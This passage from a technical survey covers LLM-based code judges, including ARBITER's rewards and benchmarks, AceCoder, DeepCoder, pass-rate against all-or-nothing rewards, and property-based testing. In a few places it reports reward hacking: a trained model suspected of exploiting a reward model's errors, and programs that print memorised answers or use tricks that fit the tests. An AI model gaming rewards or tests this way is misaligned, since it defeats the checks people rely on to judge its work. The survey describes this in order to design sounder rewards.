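A correct acceptance receives the full reward of 1.00, because no single input can prove a program correct. ARBITER can still guess, but the reward for guessing is low. On the training set, accepting every program would average 0.15, and rejecting every program with a legal input that doesn't break it would average about 0.17. If ARBITER breaks a program that the official tests accepted, it receives an extra 0.10. The diagnosis receives no reward, because no program can check it automatically.

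Over 50 training steps, the median attempt grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens, and the share of attempts that the system aborted, nearly always for running out of time, rose from 14% to 27%. Deng and colleagues then penalised successful attempts that were longer than three quarters of the best attempts on the same program. In a run where this penalty always applied, attempts eventually became too short, and the share of incorrect programs the model could break fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. They therefore applied the penalty only in some phases.

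### UOJ-Bench and USACO-Judge

*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UOJ-Bench, a benchmark built from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese website for contest programmers. The site's users can "hack" a program that has passed all the tests by submitting an input that breaks it. The site checks that the input is legal, gets the expected output from a reference solution and, if the hack succeeds, adds the input to its tests. The benchmark's hacking task has 479 easy programs, which fail the standard tests, and 1,046 hard ones, which passed those tests until a user hacked them.

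In the original experiments, models had one attempt and no tools. The strongest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, broke 61% of the easy programs and 44% of the hard ones. Among the hard programs, it broke 60% of those for problems it could solve and 30% of those for problems it could not. A judge can therefore sometimes find a counterexample without solving the problem, which makes the test oracle problem less severe for rejections.

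Every program in this task is faulty, so a judge that rejects everything has a verdict accuracy of 100%. The earlier benchmark in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) has the same limitation, because the model is told that the program is incorrect. Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge to also test whether judges accept correct programs. It contains 300 correct and 600 incorrect programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USACO contests. Five language models and five human programmers wrote them, and the incorrect ones range from programs that fail most tests to programs that are almost correct. USACO publishes its tests and solutions but no code to check whether a new input is legal, so experienced programmers wrote a checker for each problem. The dataset page, *USACO Judge*, includes these checkers and a reference solution for each problem, so other researchers can verify new counterexamples.

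The official labels are sometimes wrong. Besides the slow program above, ARBITER broke an officially accepted solution to a problem that asks for an array with specified minimum and maximum values over certain ranges. The program used 0 to mean "no minimum given", but 0 is also a legal minimum. On a 14-byte input asking for a one-element array whose minimum is 0, it reported that no solution exists, although [0] is one. When a checked input breaks an officially accepted program, Deng and colleagues count the program as incorrect in their evaluation.

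Such errors are common on some problems. Xu and colleagues took 5,060 programs that had passed every test on the Universal Online Judge, favouring problems with many past hacks. GPT-OSS-120B broke more than 10% of them with repeated attempts. *CodeHacker* (2026) identified about 6,000 cases in a large contest dataset where the original, weaker tests had given a program the wrong verdict.

### The same model without tools, with tools and after training

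The next table compares three versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Counterexample success is the share of incorrect programs that the judge broke with a legal input. The first row covers both benchmarks, and the other rows cover only their hard parts.

| Measure | No tools | Tools | Tools and training (ARBITER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample success, overall | 16.10% | 40.61% | 62.67% |
| Counterexample success, UOJ-Bench | 10.85% | 31.47% | 50.66% |
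| Counterexample success, USACO-Judge | 21.65% | 45.88% | 79.38% |
| Verdict accuracy, UOJ-Bench | 87.57% | 67.43% | 83.40% |
| Verdict accuracy, USACO-Judge | 64.55% | 65.34% | 84.50% |
| Correct programs accepted, USACO-Judge | 24.58% | 61.43% | 67.32% |

The version without tools has the highest verdict accuracy of the three on UOJ-Bench, mainly because it rejects most programs, whether or not they are correct. It broke only 11% of the programs on that benchmark, and it accepted only a quarter of the correct programs on USACO-Judge.

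Tools made the untrained model's counterexamples more reliable. On the hard part of USACO-Judge, 73% of the legal inputs it proposed broke the program, compared with 28% without tools. But it offered a counterexample for only 70% of the incorrect programs, down from 87% without tools. It probably accepted more of them because they passed the tests it had written. Its verdict accuracy therefore hardly changed on hard problems, though it rose from 66% to 86% on easy ones. TIR-Judge's untrained model, which was older and smaller, did worse with tools.

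Training improved both steps. ARBITER offered a counterexample for 92% of the incorrect programs, and 87% of its legal inputs broke the program. One attempt by ARBITER did better than eight by the version without tools on every part of both benchmarks, so extra attempts did not make up for the lack of tools and training.

Xu and colleagues found much less benefit from running code. In their experiment, GPT-OSS-120B saw the candidate's output after each failed counterexample and could try again, up to ten times. It did no better than with ten independent attempts. The models differ, and ARBITER can also run experiments of its choice in the sandbox before it commits to an answer, whereas GPT-OSS-120B received feedback only on finished attempts.

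### Larger models and the cost of a verdict

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found more counterexamples than ARBITER, and did so in a single response without running code. In this table, verdict accuracy covers all of USACO-Judge, and cost is Deng and colleagues' estimate for the text a judge generates about one program.

| Judge | Runs code | Counterexample success | Verdict accuracy | Cost per verdict |
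|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | no | 81.5% | 91.9% | $0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 75.7% | 86.1% | $1.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | no | 66.3% | 84.7% | $0.26 |
| ARBITER | yes | 62.7% | 87.4% | $0.0045 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | yes | 57.8% | 83.2% | $0.030 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | yes | 40.6% | 71.4% | $0.0063 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | no | 16.1% | 65.1% | $0.0011 |

ARBITER's main advantage is its price. Its verdicts cost about a 65th as much as GPT-5.5's and a 250th as much as Claude's. The real gap is probably smaller, because the estimates leave out the cost of the sandbox and of the text that a model reads. ARBITER takes 14 to 19 turns per program and processes its earlier work again at each turn, while the other judges read the program once. The table doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 or Claude would do with tools.

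### Choosing among many programs

To select a program, ARBITER reviews every candidate separately, either once or eight times. The system then picks at random from the candidates ARBITER accepted most often, or from the whole pool if it accepted none. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct when Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters wrote 64 candidates per problem.

| Method | LiveCodeBench, 30B | OJBench, 30B | LiveCodeBench, 235B | OJBench, 235B |
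|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2% | 28.9% | 74.7% | 37.1% |
| CodeT | 70.5% | 32.1% | 79.2% | 40.6% |
| CodeRM | 71.4% | 31.3% | 80.3% | 39.5% |
| Random inputs | 70.4% | 34.1% | 78.9% | 44.2% |
| Agentic Verifier | 73.7% | 34.9% | 82.9% | 48.6% |
| ARBITER, one review | 82.6% | 43.6% | 87.7% | 53.3% |
| ARBITER, eight reviews | 84.6% | 46.3% | 89.3% | 56.1% |
| Perfect choice | 86.3% | 50.0% | 92.6% | 62.1% |

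ARBITER's lead is large, but the comparison is not exact. Deng and colleagues tested ARBITER on new pools of candidates, generated with the same models, and took the other methods' results from Ma and colleagues. A random choice succeeds about equally often in the old and new pools, so the new ones are probably not much easier. ARBITER's results varied by at most 1.25 points between repeats, far less than its lead.

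The amount of compute also differs. At the average price above, reviewing 64 candidates once would cost about $0.29 per problem, and reviewing each eight times would cost $2.30. Agentic Verifier also uses a lot of compute, with up to 512 sessions per problem, compared with 64 for one ARBITER review of each candidate. ARBITER starts from a newer base model, which may account for part of its lead.

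### Diagnoses and repair

Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers check 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses of programs written by GPT-OSS-120B. The programmers judged 332 correct, 65 incorrect and 3 too vague to be useful. Their independent labels agreed in all 400 cases, which is unusual for a task like this.

Of the correct diagnoses, 169 concerned correct programs and 163 described a real bug. Among those 163, 134 identified the faulty code and 88 also included a way to fix it. The most common mistake, in 37 of the 65 incorrect diagnoses, was to claim a bug in an officially accepted program without a counterexample that confirmed it. Another 21 were about how a program would run when it didn't compile.

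When a diagnosis came with a counterexample, the input broke the program in 71.6% of cases if the diagnosis was correct and in 10.3% if it was incorrect or vague. Rewarding inputs that break the program therefore also favours correct diagnoses, although a correct diagnosis earns no reward if its input doesn't break the program.

In the repair experiment, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B revised their own programs up to eight times. On the 12 hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120B's starting programs averaged 12.8 points out of 100. Eight revisions without feedback raised the average to 21.8. Revisions guided by ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis raised it to 32.8, and these stopped once ARBITER accepted the program. In both cases, the model was allowed only one official submission. When it could make eight submissions and keep the best, it reached 39.1 points with ARBITER's feedback and 35.5 with the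 official judge's verdict and score.

The diagnosis helped the repair model more than the counterexample generator did. Providing the verdict and diagnosis beat providing the verdict and generator in 10 of 12 comparisons, and adding the generator to the diagnosis did not consistently help. The repair model saw the generator's source code but apparently couldn't run it, which may be why it gained so little from it.

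Deng and colleagues also tested ARBITER on the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which allows 50 submissions per problem. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the programs and revised them with ARBITER's feedback, which doesn't use any submissions. The expected score rose from 240.49 points before any revision to 385.46 after four rounds, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. With feedback from the official judge, where every verdict uses a submission, the expected score was 334.6.

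This shows what ARBITER can add when submissions are scarce, but the two methods had very different amounts of compute. The official-judge version started with ten programs per problem. The ARBITER version started with 50 for each part of a problem that it treated separately, which came to 400 programs for the eight parts of Magic City.

### False acceptances against false rejections

The reward determines how confident ARBITER should be before it accepts a program. Suppose it has found no input that breaks the program and estimates that the program is correct with probability p. Accepting earns p on average. Rejecting with a legal input that doesn't break the program earns 0.20 if the program is incorrect. Assuming that a wrong rejection earns nothing, rejecting this way earns 0.20 × (1 − p) on average, so ARBITER does better by accepting whenever p is above 1/6.

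Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for each false acceptance, which raises this threshold to about 0.41. They compared two otherwise identical training runs on the 210 correct and 420 incorrect programs in the hard part of USACO-Judge.

| Penalty for a false acceptance | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Share of acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 161 | 46 | 77.8% |
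| 0.5 | 132 | 31 | 81.0% |

The penalty prevented 15 false acceptances but caused 29 more false rejections. Deng and colleagues left it out of the final version, though they do not claim that either setting is best for every use.

Repair stops too early if the judge accepts a faulty program, while rejecting a correct program leads to another revision, which can damage it. On nine of the easier problems, eight revisions without feedback lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score from 69.5 to 52.4.

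False acceptances do the most harm in selection when few candidates are correct. Among programs written by the 30-billion-parameter model, ARBITER accepted 88.8% of the correct ones and 3.6% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, if 20 of 100 candidates are correct, a program picked from the accepted ones has about an 86% chance of being correct. If only 2 are correct, the chance falls to about 33%. These rates are averages over all problems, and false acceptances are probably more common on the hard ones, so a penalty would be most useful there.

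A user can also ask for a working counterexample before trusting a rejection. ARBITER's reported rates imply that, on the hard part of USACO-Judge, about 72% of its rejections come with an input that breaks the program. Another 15% are rejections of correct programs, and the rest correctly reject a program but lack a working counterexample. A counterexample is easy to check with a reference solution, but a new problem has none. A user can sometimes check the input by hand instead, because 66% to 89% of ARBITER's legal inputs, depending on the part of the benchmark, are smaller than 1 KB.

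## Scoring programs that fail only a few tests: AceCoder and DeepCoder

Many of the programs ARBITER trained on pass most of their tests but not all. A judge that returns only a verdict has to reject such a program. If the judge returns a score instead, the score is usually the fraction of tests the program passes, which depends heavily on which tests the judge wrote.

Suppose a function must return the mean of a list, or a given default value if the list is empty. The candidate ignores the default and returns `sum(nums) / len(nums)`, so it is right for every list except the empty one, where it crashes. If one of the judge's 20 tests uses an empty list, the candidate passes 19 and scores 0.95. If 10 of the 20 tests use an empty list, each with a different default, the same program scores 0.50.

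There are four common ways to score it:

- All or nothing: the program scores 1 if it passes every test, and 0 otherwise.
- Fraction: the score is the share of tests passed.
- Groups: as in programming olympiads, each group of tests has its own points, and the program earns them only if it passes every test in the group.
- Weights: test k has weight wₖ, and the score is Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where sₖ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Equal weights give the fraction.

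A second program should answer YES or NO to a question about its input, but it always prints NO. The correct answer is NO in 60% of the tests.

| Scoring rule | Mean, 1 of 20 tests empty | Mean, 10 of 20 tests empty | Always prints NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weights | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

For the mean, the two groups are empty and non-empty lists, and empty lists count for a fifth of the total. For the other program, the groups are small and large inputs. Each group includes tests with both answers, and YES and NO each count for half the total. With ten empty lists, the fraction of tests passed ranks a program that never reads its input above one that is right on every non-empty list. Groups and weights remove the effect of how many tests of each kind the judge wrote, but someone has to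 choose the groups and weights.

Even the number of tests is partly arbitrary. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) points out that a test normally stops at its first failing assertion. If the mean function fails only the one assertion out of 20 that uses an empty list, it scores 0.95 when each assertion is a separate test, 0.75 when the assertions are split evenly into four tests, and 0 when they are all in one test.

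### How AceCoder turns pass rates into preferences

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the fraction of tests passed only to decide which of two programs is better. They trained AceCodeRM, a reward model that reads code without running it, in five steps.

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrote about 124,000 Python questions as clearly structured exercises and wrote around 20 tests for each.
2. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote a program for each question. Zeng and colleagues deleted every test that this program failed, then every question with fewer than five tests left. That left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.
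3. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 16 programs per question, and a script ran them on the tests.
4. Two programs formed a pair if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests, the worse one passed at least one, and their pass rates differed by more than 40 percentage points.
5. The reward model learned from about 300,000 such pairs to score the better program higher, using the same formula as CodeScaler.

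Zeng and colleagues required a 40-point gap because a small difference in pass rate may not mean that one program is more accurate. They left out programs that passed no tests because many had failed due to a small syntax error or a missing package.

These thresholds largely avoid the problem of the nearly correct program. With 20 tests, a program that passes all of them can be paired only with one that passes between 1 and 11. It is never paired with one that passes 19, so the reward model isn't directly trained to tell correct programs from almost correct ones. The mean function can even be the preferred program in a pair when it scores 0.95, and the rejected one when it scores 0.50. The program that always prints NO appears in no pair, because it scores 0.60 and even a perfect program does not beat it by more than 40 points.

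The filter in step 2, like ConVerTest's, can delete correct tests because the program used for filtering fails them, but it still improved the results overall. When AceCodeRM chose among 16 programs written by Llama-3.1-8B, filtering raised the average score over four benchmarks from 45.2% to 47.7%. For programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average rose from 56.6% to 57.6%, although the score on HumanEval+ fell from 86.0% to 82.9%.

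With 64 programs to choose from, the 7-billion-parameter AceCodeRM raised Llama's average to 49.3%, compared with 40.9% for the single answer Llama gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a stronger model, improved only from 55.2% to 57.8%. Perfect choices would have raised Llama to 72.3% and Qwen to 78.9%, so the reward model missed most of the possible gain.

### How many programs fail only on the added tests

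EvalPlus (2023) showed how often programs that pass a benchmark's tests are still wrong. It added more and harder tests to HumanEval and MBPP to create HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Zeng and colleagues report scores with and without the added tests, and the difference is the share of programs that pass the original tests but fail the added ones.

| Programs | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Rejected | MBPP | MBPP+ | Rejected |
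|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 92.7% | 87.2% | 6% | 87.6% | 72.2% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random choice | 61.7% | 54.9% | 11% | 64.5% | 54.5% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chosen by AceCodeRM | 81.7% | 74.4% | 9% | 74.6% | 61.9% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, random choice | 86.0% | 80.1% | 7% | 77.9% | 65.6% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, chosen by AceCodeRM | 90.9% | 85.4% | 6% | 87.6% | 73.8% | 16% |

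On MBPP, roughly one in six passing programs fails under stricter tests. GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, does no better than the others in this respect. MBPP's descriptions are usually only a sentence long, so some of these failures may involve cases the description doesn't specify.

AceCodeRM much more often chooses programs that pass the original tests, but on MBPP the added tests still reject about the same share of those programs. This fits its training, which included no comparisons between a correct program and one that fails a single test. The training may not be the cause, though, because the reward model also finds passing programs for harder problems, where subtle faults are probably more common.

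### Why DeepCoder gives no partial credit

For reinforcement learning, Zeng and colleagues compared AceCodeRM's score with an all-or-nothing reward based on the same model-written tests. The all-or-nothing reward gave the better average for two of three starting models. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, whose average rose from 44.4% to 52.3% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 49.1% with the reward model. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to exploit errors in AceCodeRM's scores.

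Luo, Tan and colleagues at Agentica and Together AI also used an all-or-nothing reward to train DeepCoder-14B on 24,000 contest problems. Each problem had an official solution that passed all its tests. According to The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*, each problem also needed at least five tests, and when a problem had many, the reward used only the 15 most challenging. *Open, Compact Code Generator* adds that input length determined which tests counted as challenging.

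VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that DeepCoder refuses partial credit to stop the model from printing memorised answers or optimising for simple edge cases. Suppose 3 of 20 tests are the examples in the problem statement. If the score were the fraction of tests passed, a program that only printed those three answers would earn 0.15, more than a real attempt that failed every test. If 60% of the answers are NO, a program that always prints NO would pass all 15 of 15 independent tests about once in 2,100 attempts.

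However, choosing tests by length can leave out the test that exposes a bug. An empty list is the shortest possible input, so if a problem has hundreds of tests, the empty-list test would probably not be among the 15. The faulty mean function would then earn the full reward despite all-or-nothing scoring.

DeepCoder solved 60.6% of recent LiveCodeBench problems, up from 53.0% for the model it started from. The gain can't be credited to the reward rule alone, because the training changed several other things, including how long the model could reason. When both models had to stop after 16,000 tokens, DeepCoder scored lower than its starting model (45.6% against 50.2%).

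### A direct comparison of the two rewards

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three models, changing only the reward. One version received the fraction of tests each program passed, and the other received 1 only if the program passed them all. They trained the models on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, and tested them on 403 later ones. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem.

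The main training method, GRPO, compares the programs written for the same problem. If rᵢ is the reward of program i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group, the program's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid division by zero. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. RLOO, the second method, subtracts the average reward of the other programs and doesn't divide by σ.

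The table shows the chance that one program is correct and the chance that at least one of 16 is.

| Starting model and method | One program, all or nothing | One program, fraction | Any of 16, all or nothing | Any of 16, fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
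| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

For a single program, the two rewards are about equal except with Qwen3-4B, where the all-or-nothing reward is 2.2 points better. With 16 programs, the all-or-nothing reward is ahead in every row, though only by about seven to nine problems out of 403. The fractional reward sped up early learning with GRPO, but this advantage disappeared as training went on.

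This is surprising, because the fraction, like CodeScaler's score, still provides feedback when all 16 programs fail. Under the fraction, 47% of the programs in groups with differing rewards scored between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues found that this extra feedback often favours the wrong programs. In one problem, each cell of a grid must receive the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the cells into one enormous number, then divided it by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to the correct method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Suppose one program in a group scores 0.84 and the other three score 0.20. The mean is 0.36, so the slow program gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then favours the slow approach, even if the other three programs need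 only a small fix.

To see how common this is, they took 392 problems on which all 16 programs failed and had DeepSeek-R1 compare each program with a correct solution. It labelled programs helpful if they were close to that solution, and harmful if they used a different algorithm, were too slow or relied on tricks that fit the tests. Both kinds of program appeared in 318 problems, and in 36.5% of those the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 57% of all 392 problems, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one had a negative advantage.

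The labels come from a judge that only reads code, so they are less certain than test results. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and several versions of the prompt, the first figure stayed between 29% and 37%, but the second fell to between 21% and 27%. The fraction also ranked the best helpful program at least as high as the best harmful one in most cases, so it is a noisy but still useful measure of progress.

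Two compromises did no better. In the first, Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight, imitating a reward by Xiaomi's MiMo team that groups tests by difficulty. With the first model in the table, this gave 40.4% for one program and 55.3% for any of 16. The imitation may not be exact, because Xiaomi has not published all the details of its reward. The second compromise rewarded the fraction of tests passed for the first 256 steps and switched to all or nothing afterwards. It gave 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as all or nothing throughout.

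*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Its model scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench when trained with the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and 59.2% with an all-or-nothing reward. It also reports higher average rewards during training with the fraction, but this is weak evidence because a program's fraction can never be lower than its all-or-nothing score. The 1.8-point gain is better evidence, though it comes from a single comparison. If the fraction mainly speeds up early learning, as Li and colleagues found with GRPO, differences in training length could explain some of the disagreement.

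### When one of the tests may be wrong

Li and colleagues used tests that known solutions had passed. A judge that writes its own tests for a new problem has no known solutions to check them against, and under all-or-nothing scoring a single wrong test can give a correct program a score of 0. If each of 16 tests is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 16 are right 85% of the time. With probability 0.95, all 16 are right only 44% of the time, so a correct program would score 0 on more than half of problems. AceCoder and DeepCoder avoid this by keeping only tests that at least one program passes.

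In best-of-N selection, scoring by the fraction of tests passed and all-or-nothing scoring differ only when no candidate passes every test. Otherwise, both choose from the candidates that pass them all. If no candidate passes every test and the tests are all correct, every candidate is incorrect, so neither rule can select a correct program. The fraction is useful when a test is wrong, because it can still select a correct program that fails that test.

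### When an edge case should decide the verdict

If the specification states what must happen on a legal input, a confirmed failure on that input makes the program incorrect, however rare the input is. The specification for the mean function explicitly covered empty lists, so the judge should reject the program whether it scores 0.95 or 0.50. The judge can still report the score, since a developer will want to know that the program needs one extra line and not a new algorithm. If the specification rules the input out, as it does with empty lists for `second_largest`, the judge should drop the test.

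Sometimes the specification doesn't mention the case being tested. If the description of the mean function had left out empty lists, a crash, None and 0 would all be defensible, and a test that accepted only one of them would check for behaviour nobody requested. Testing for unspecified behaviour was the most common fault among the invalid tests that Taherkhani and colleagues examined.

Serious harm is an exception. Suppose a clean-up script must delete files older than a given number of days, but it treats a missing number as 0 and deletes everything. The description may not cover a missing number, and the case may be one test in a hundred, but a score of 0.99 would be badly misleading because no reasonable user wants a missing number to delete everything. For harmless cases, such as the mean of an empty list, the judge can run the input, leave the result out of the score and tell the user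 what the program does.

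## Property-based testing and fuzzing by language models

Most of the tests described so far pair one input with one expected output, and working out that output can be as hard as solving the task. Property-based testing doesn't need expected outputs. The tester states a property, a condition that must hold for every valid input, and a library such as Python's Hypothesis checks it on many generated inputs.

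In symbols, if f is the program, X the set of possible inputs and pre(x) the condition that x is legal, the test looks for exceptions to

for every x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

The input space X is usually too large to try in full, so the test samples it. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides the test into a generator, which should draw only legal inputs, and an oracle, which evaluates the property P on each one.

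### A fault in a run-length encoder

A run-length encoder replaces each run of equal characters with its length and the character, so "aaa" becomes "3a". One property is that decoding the encoded text returns the original:

```python
import re
from itertools import groupby
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def encode(text):
    return "".join(f"{len(list(run))}{char}" for char, run in groupby(text))

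def decode(code):
    return "".join(char * int(n) for n, char in re.findall(r"(\d+)(\D)", code))

@given(st.text())
def test_round_trip(text):
    assert decode(encode(text)) == text
```

The property fails on "33333a". The encoder writes "53" for the five 3s and "1a" for the last letter, which gives "531a", and the decoder turns that into 531 copies of "a". The encoder is at fault because it also encodes 531 copies of "a" as "531a", so no decoder could tell the two texts apart.

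Hypothesis shrinks a failing input by trying shorter and simpler versions and keeping those that still fail. Here it can remove characters until only "3" is left, then replace that with "0". The encoder writes "0" as "10", which the decoder reads as a number with no character after it, so it returns an empty text. The smaller example clearly shows that the encoder can't handle digits.

The generator matters as much as the property. If the generator drew only letters, this test would always pass. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, so a run has only about a 10% chance of finding a fault that one in 1,000 generated inputs triggers.

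### Weak properties and metamorphic relations

Another correct property is that every character in the input must appear in the encoding. The faulty encoder passes this test on every input, including "33333a", since its output "531a" contains both "3" and "a". An encoder that leaves out the counts and writes "aaa" as "a" also passes on every input. Running the test on more inputs doesn't help, because the property is too weak to exclude either fault.

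Early models often wrote weak or unusable tests. Vikram, Sunshine and Lemieux (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, gave three models the documentation of 40 functions from ten Python libraries. A good test had to run without errors of its own, assert only true properties, and fail when the researchers changed the function to violate a documented property. The best model, GPT-4, wrote correct tests for only 21% of the documented properties. One of its invalid tests generated arbitrarily large numbers of days and weeks for Python's `timedelta`, which represents a length of time, and some of these values caused an overflow error before the test could check anything.

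A metamorphic relation is a property that connects two or more runs of a program. In the earlier task of counting the ways to cover a board with dominoes, turning the board by 90 degrees doesn't change the answer, so the program must return the same number for 6 × 8 as for 8 × 6. A tester can check this without knowing the correct number. A mismatch proves that at least one answer is wrong, but a program that returns 0 for every board would pass.

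### Fuzzing and what a model adds

Fuzzing also runs a program on many generated inputs, but its usual oracle is a crash or an alarm from a sanitizer, a tool that checks the running program for errors such as reading outside an array. This implicit oracle would miss the encoder's fault on "33333a".

A fuzzer needs a harness, the code that starts the program and passes it inputs. It also needs inputs that the program doesn't reject immediately. Random bytes almost never form a valid C program, so a compiler would reject them before running most of its code. A language model can write the harness and use the documentation to write a generator of valid inputs. With a model's help, Naziri and colleagues wrote harnesses for databases, system software and compilers in about 30 minutes each.

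A model can also supply properties. Naziri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 5 write property-based tests for ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC and Clang compilers. One test compared the text-replacement function in ArangoDB, another database, with Python's. The test failed because ArangoDB, when given an empty string, returned null instead of an empty string. The developers merged a fix the next day. Of the 180 bugs the researchers reported, 156 were wrong results of this kind, which a crash check would miss.

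Specialised fuzzers are still better at finding crashes. In 12-hour runs, the compiler fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, while the agent's tests found four others. MetaMut also covered more of the compilers' code, although the agent's tests targeted only 30 features of each compiler. The two approaches could work together, with a fuzzer generating the inputs and a model supplying the properties to check.

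### Properties in place of expected outputs

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Property-Generated Solver, which uses properties to find and repair faults in generated code. Suppose a program must list the prime factors of a number but leaves out repeats, so it returns [2] for 4. The tester can detect the fault by checking whether the program's factors multiply to the original number, since here they give 2 instead of 4. This is easier than writing an expected output, which requires the tester to factor the number.

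The solver works in rounds:

1. One agent, the Generator, writes a program.
2. Another agent, the Tester, derives five properties from the problem description and turns them into code that checks them.
3. The system discards any check that contradicts the public tests, which are the examples supplied with the problem.
4. The Tester writes 64 inputs, and the system runs the program on them with the remaining checks inserted.
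5. If a check fails, the Generator receives the violated property, the program's output and the failing input with the fewest tokens, and revises the program.

The loop stops when the program passes every check and public test, or after five revisions. The solver picks the shortest failing input it already has, whereas Hypothesis keeps simplifying a failing input.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved under the hidden official tests. Self-Edit revises code using test results, and Self-Debug has the model explain its code and simulate a debugging session. CodeContests is another set of contest problems.

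| Model and benchmark | First program | CodeT | Self-Edit | Self-Debug | Property-Generated Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, LiveCodeBench | 64.4 | 70.8 | 73.6 | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, CodeContests | 38.1 | 42.9 | 44.8 | 45.8 | 49.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LiveCodeBench | 63.1 | 68.2 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, CodeContests | 42.1 | 44.3 | 48.5 | 49.9 | 55.9 |

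The solver beats the next best method by 2.7 to 6.0 points in every row. The lead can't be attributed entirely to properties, because the methods also differ in which inputs they try and how they present a failure.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the properties. After a program failed a public test, the model had one chance to repair it, using either the expected output or a description of the same failure as a violated property. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, the success rate was 28.1% before repair, 32.0% with the expected output and 36.2% with the property.

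He and colleagues also added the solver's parts one at a time, using DeepSeek-R1 32B on LiveCodeBench. Choosing the shortest failing input added 2.8 points, model-written properties added 1.3, discarding properties that contradicted the public tests added 3.1, and repeated revision added 4.9. Filtering the properties therefore helped more than generating them, but a judge can't filter this way if the task has no public tests.

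The argument for the solver is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. On 100 LiveCodeBench problems, the same model solved 63, but for 87 it wrote a property that separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. It solved 32% of the hard problems and wrote such a property for 76% of them.

However, a property that separates one set of solutions can still miss faults in other programs. In another analysis on LiveCodeBench, 25.3% of the first programs gave wrong answers. Inserting the property checks exposed about half of these, but 12.6% of all programs still gave wrong answers without violating a property. The share of programs that passed stayed at 64.4%, so the checks apparently rejected no correct ones. A judge that used these properties alone would rarely reject correct programs but would accept about half of those that gave wrong answers.

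### Searching 100 Python packages for bugs

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to code that people already use. The agent is a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.1. It reads a module's documentation, its source code, and the code that calls its functions, which shows what inputs they normally receive. It then proposes properties, such as a round trip or agreement between a fast and a simple implementation, and tests them with Hypothesis. When a test fails, the agent decides whether to report a bug or revise the test.

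The agent examined 933 modules in 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports, at $5.56 each. Opus 4.1 scored the reports, and two researchers reviewed 50 drawn at random from the top 80%. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be real and worth reporting to the maintainers, though they often disagreed before discussing their answers. If none of the reports in the bottom 20% described real bugs, the share of real bugs across all reports would be about 45%.

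Scoring with a stricter guide identified the best reports more reliably. Of the 21 reports that received full marks, 18 described real bugs and 17 were worth reporting.

The researchers sent five bugs to maintainers, who merged fixes for three:

- NumPy's function for sampling from the Wald distribution, which has only positive values, sometimes returned negative numbers because of rounding errors.
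- A function in AWS Lambda Powertools, which should split a dictionary into chunks, returned the first chunk again and again. The property was that combining the chunks must restore the dictionary.
- A function in the tokenizers package left out the closing parenthesis in a colour code.

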